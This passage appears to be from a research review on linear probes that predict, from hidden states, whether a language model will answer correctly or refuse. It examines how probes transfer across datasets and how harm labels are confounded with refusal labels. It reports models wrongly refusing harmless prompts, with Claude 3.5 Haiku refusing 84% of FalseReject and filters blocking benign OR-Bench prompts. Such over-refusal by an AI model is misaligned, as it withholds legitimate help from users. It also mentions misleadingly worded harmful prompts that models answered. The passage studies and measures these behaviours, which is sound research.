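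Davidov and colleagues also moved probes and thresholds between GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and OlympiadBench, which has competition problems. One of their two models solves 87% of GSM8K and 16% of OlympiadBench. Transferred probes beat all the baselines in both directions, and the probe trained on GSM8K came close to one trained on OlympiadBench. But the comparison measured the accuracy of the remaining answers when each method stopped the same share of answers, and that accuracy depends on how the method ranks answers. The 1.2-point figure comes from halves of the same dataset, so it doesn't show that a GSM8K threshold would stop the intended share of OlympiadBench answers.

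### When the ranking is lost

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a case that no threshold could repair. Its probes for risky requests had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on the original kind of test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on a set of closely matched pairs. With new thresholds chosen from labeled pairs, the error rate was still between 23% and 33%.

The same limit applies to pre-generation probes transferred between medical questions and reading comprehension, where AUROC averages about 0.50. With enough target labels, Platt scaling would give nearly every question a probability equal to the new dataset's error rate. Those probabilities would be well calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

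## Do the same methods work for predicting refusals?

Some of the same methods may work for predicting refusals, but there is far less evidence for refusals than for correctness. A literature search found no leave-one-dataset-out test in which a pre-generation probe predicted whether the model would refuse. In the closest experiments, the probe either predicts whether a prompt is harmful, rather than whether the model will refuse it, or is trained and tested on the same dataset.

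### Declining a request and not knowing the answer

Refusing a request as harmful depends on what the user is asking for and how cautious the model is. Refusing by saying "I don't know" depends largely on whether the model has learned the fact, so predicting this kind of refusal is close to predicting correctness.

The correctness probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave lower scores to questions that led to "I don't know" than to questions that led to wrong answers. Both counted as incorrect in training, so the labels alone don't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the probe's direction also measures confidence. But part of the effect could come from the training data. If the hidden states before "I don't know" are unusual, they shift the average for incorrect answers toward them, and the probe learns to give them low scores. Training a probe without the "I don't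 know" examples and then scoring them would test this.

A correctness probe can therefore flag many "I don't know" answers, but separating them from wrong answers is a different task, which depends on how readily the model refuses as well as on what it knows. The three models that Kazei compared on ConfabQA were about equally accurate (30% to 32%). But when they failed to correctly answer questions about events after the training cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third of the time.

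Kazei trained probes to tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers and compared them with classifiers that use only features of the question. On ConfabQA, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers for Qwen and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. The lead for Llama was 2.2 points, which could be noise. But probes that separated Llama's refusals from all its other responses led by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA.

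Qwen's probe seems to work partly by detecting the first word of the answer. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction favors most are all forms of "as". When Kazei pushed hidden states along this direction, nearly all the previously wrong answers began like refusals, but only about 30% ended as refusals. A probe like this might miss refusals on another dataset if they begin differently.

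Kazei tested only whether correctness probes transfer between datasets, because Qwen and Gemma refused too few questions on PopQA and TriviaQA to test refusal probes the same way. Llama refused enough questions for this test, but nobody has run it. Qwen's correctness probe worked best in the middle of the network, while its refusal probe worked best in the last layer, so researchers should choose the layer separately for each behavior.

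### Harmful prompts and refused prompts

Training data for harm refusals often combine harmful prompts from one collection with harmless prompts from another. If the harmful prompts are mostly short questions and the harmless ones are mostly instructions, a probe can separate them by style. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Badly placed thresholds may explain part of that loss.

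The label is a second problem, because "harmful" describes the prompt, not whether the model refused it. *FalseReject* (2025) gave eight models the same harmless prompts. Mistral 7B refused 18% of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 84%, so no single set of refusal labels could be right for both. A probe named for refusal may also be trained on a different label. The probe in *LatentRefusal* (2026) predicts whether a database contains what is needed to answer a question, rather than whether the model will decline.

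A probe that only detects harm can look like an excellent refusal predictor. XSTest has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, according to *ORFuzz* (2025). Suppose that a model refuses all 200 harmful prompts and 7 of the harmless ones. A perfect harm detector gives every harmful prompt a score of 1 and every harmless prompt a score of 0. Its AUROC for predicting refusals is

(200 + 7 · ½) / 207 = 0.983

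because the 7 wrongly refused prompts tie with all the harmless prompts that the model answered. Among the harmless prompts alone, its AUROC is 0.5, so it says nothing about which of them the model will refuse. Refusal probes should therefore be scored separately on harmless and harmful prompts.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful responses can't detect wrongful refusals, because a refusal is safe text whether or not it was justified. The paper searches for typical refusal phrases instead.

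With commercial models, a separate filter may block the prompt before the model responds. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard for Opus 5, while the model itself refused another 6.2%. A benchmark that counts both as refusals gives the wrong labels for a probe on the model's hidden states.

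### Rewriting prompts and keeping similar ones together

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, tried to remove the style shortcut when building their training data:

1. **Mix datasets.** They took harmful prompts from five public datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They removed duplicates and borderline prompts that don't usually lead to refusals.
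2. **Rewrite in the other style.** They gave a language model one harmful and one harmless prompt at a time. It wrote a new harmless prompt in the style of the harmful one, and a new harmful prompt in the style of the harmless one. For example, "Identify a song that describes the following situation" became "How can I describe the following situation with a song?" because the harmful prompt in that pair began with "How can I".
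3. **Keep similar prompts together.** They converted every prompt to an embedding and grouped prompts whose embeddings were within a cosine distance of 0.3. Each group went entirely into training, validation or testing, so the test set contained few close copies of training prompts.

The final set had 4,982 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. At least 27% of the harmful ones must be rewrites, because the five source datasets had only 3,620 harmful prompts before filtering.

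Linear probes on the last prompt token predicted the labels almost perfectly. The table shows the best result from the first half of each model's layers.

| Model | Accuracy after the first layer | Best accuracy in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.9% | 99.3% (layer 10) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.0% | 99.2% (layer 17) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88.2% | 99.5% (layer 32) |

Collu and colleagues picked these layers by their test scores, but that can't have raised the results much, because many layers did about equally well. A more serious concern is that accuracy was already 88% to 89% after the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing, although the model has done very little processing by then. Simple cues such as vocabulary or topic therefore probably still separate the two classes well, and rewriting a prompt in a new style doesn't change its topic.

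The labels also come from the type of prompt, not from whether the probed model refused it. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses. Their results therefore show that a probe can use hidden states to predict whether a prompt belongs to the harmful class, and this often but not always matches whether the model refuses.

They didn't measure how much any of the three steps helps on an unseen dataset. They drew the training and test prompts from the same source datasets and ran no comparison without the rewriting or the grouping. Style rewriting could plausibly improve transfer. A simple test would be to train probes with and without the rewritten prompts, using the same number of examples, and compare them on a dataset from a different source. Grouping similar prompts doesn't by itself give the probe new information, but it makes the test harder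 and its results more trustworthy, which could help a developer choose a better layer or penalty.

### Probes on refusal-related features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted a probe to features that affect whether the model refuses. They altered autoencoder features to find ones that changed the model's tendency to refuse, then kept those that appeared in all seven categories of harmful request they studied. This left 7 features for Gemma 2 2B and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B.

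They trained one probe on these features and another on the full hidden state, using plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. They then tested both probes on new plainly worded harmful prompts and on misleadingly worded harmful prompts, all of which the model had answered. A probe was counted as correct on a misleading prompt if it classified the prompt as harmless, which here means "the model won't refuse".

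| Accuracy | Gemma, full hidden state | Gemma, refusal features | Llama, full hidden state | Llama, refusal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Harmful prompts that the model answered | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The refusal features did much better on average for both models. A random control averaged 0.50 and 0.51, so using fewer inputs doesn't explain the gain.

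Llama's full probe put 97% of both kinds of prompt in the harmful class, so it detects harmful prompts well but predicts refusals poorly. Its training data didn't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model usually refuses plain harmful prompts and answers plain harmless ones. The selected features added information about what makes the model refuse. This may be why they helped here, while autoencoder features chosen without such tests didn't clearly improve predictions of correctness.

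However, a full probe might close the gap if it were trained on the model's actual responses to both plain and misleading prompts. Yeo and colleagues didn't test this. Their training and test prompts also come from the same dataset, and the reported comparison doesn't include harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

### Harm probes on XSTest

Although researchers often use XSTest to measure how often models refuse harmless prompts, Alpman and Altun used it to test whether probes can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Their results on it are therefore about detecting harm rather than predicting refusals, including the finding that averaging probes from several models helped slightly.

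The experiment is still useful because it includes a change of dataset. The probes learned from JBB-Behaviors, another set of harmful and harmless requests, and then scored XSTest prompts. Alpman and Altun varied how much the probe relied on its estimate of how coordinates vary together:

Σ(γ) = (1 − γ) Σ + γ v I

w = Σ(γ)⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

Here Σ is the covariance within each class, v is the average variance of a coordinate, and I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At γ = 1, the probe is a difference-of-means probe. A smaller γ gives more weight to directions that vary little in the training data.

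| γ | AUROC on XSTest, same language model | AUROC on XSTest, moved to another model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.916 | 0.866 |
| 0.1 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| 0.5 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 0.957 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The middle column changes only the dataset, and simpler probes did better there at every step. This matches the finding that strong regularization helps correctness probes when data are scarce. But it may not hold for "I don't know" answers. Kazei found that the difference of means between refusals and wrong answers reflected topic and how recent the events were, while logistic regression depended more on the opening words of a refusal. Nobody has tested which of the two transfers better.

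Thresholds transferred worse than rankings, as they often do for other probes. When Alpman and Altun set a cutoff to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset, a difference-of-means probe on the same model flagged 27% of the safe XSTest prompts. With a cutoff set on safe XSTest prompts instead, it flagged 86% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and about 5% of the safe ones. A flag on a safe prompt doesn't mean that the model refused it.

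Alpman and Altun also tested a label that does depend on the model's behavior, whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. When they moved probes to another model, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. One reason is that prompts that made one model change its answer often didn't have that effect on the other. Refusal probes moved between models would probably have the same problem, given how much the models' refusal rates differ on the same prompts.

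### Predicting the model's own refusals

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used the right kind of label, which is whether the model actually declined. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to decline malicious requests in WildJailbreak and unanswerable questions in the SelfAware and KnownUnknown datasets, then trained linear probes on the last prompt token to predict whether it would. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence passed a threshold, which was chosen on validation data to give about 90% accuracy.

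| Dataset | Reason to decline | Share of prompts with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Malicious request | 83% |
| SelfAware | Unanswerable question | 44% |
| KnownUnknown | Unanswerable question | 15% |

More than 90% of the confident predictions were right on each dataset. But these tests didn't involve new datasets, and the model was following an explicit instruction about when to decline. Ashok and May ran leave-one-dataset-out tests only for predicting which answer the model would choose in multiple-choice and sentiment tasks.

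*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) also used a model's own responses as labels and included harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. However, its probe read the hidden state after the model had finished thinking, and its 89.2% accuracy comes from a random split of seven combined datasets.

David and colleagues ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 29 datasets, but their probes predicted whether a prompt was malicious, not whether the model would refuse it. For probes that predict correctness, one study, by Jafar and colleagues, tested 92 transfers between pairs of datasets within the same group. There is no comparable result for refusals, and no transfer result for harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses.

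Those prompts are hard to study because newer models rarely refuse the standard examples. The models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. That is one to seven prompts each, too few for a reliable AUROC. The same models refused 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, which makes it a better test set. A useful experiment would be to train one probe on a model's own refusals and another on harm labels, using the same prompts from datasets other than FalseReject, and compare how well each predicts which FalseReject prompts the model refuses.
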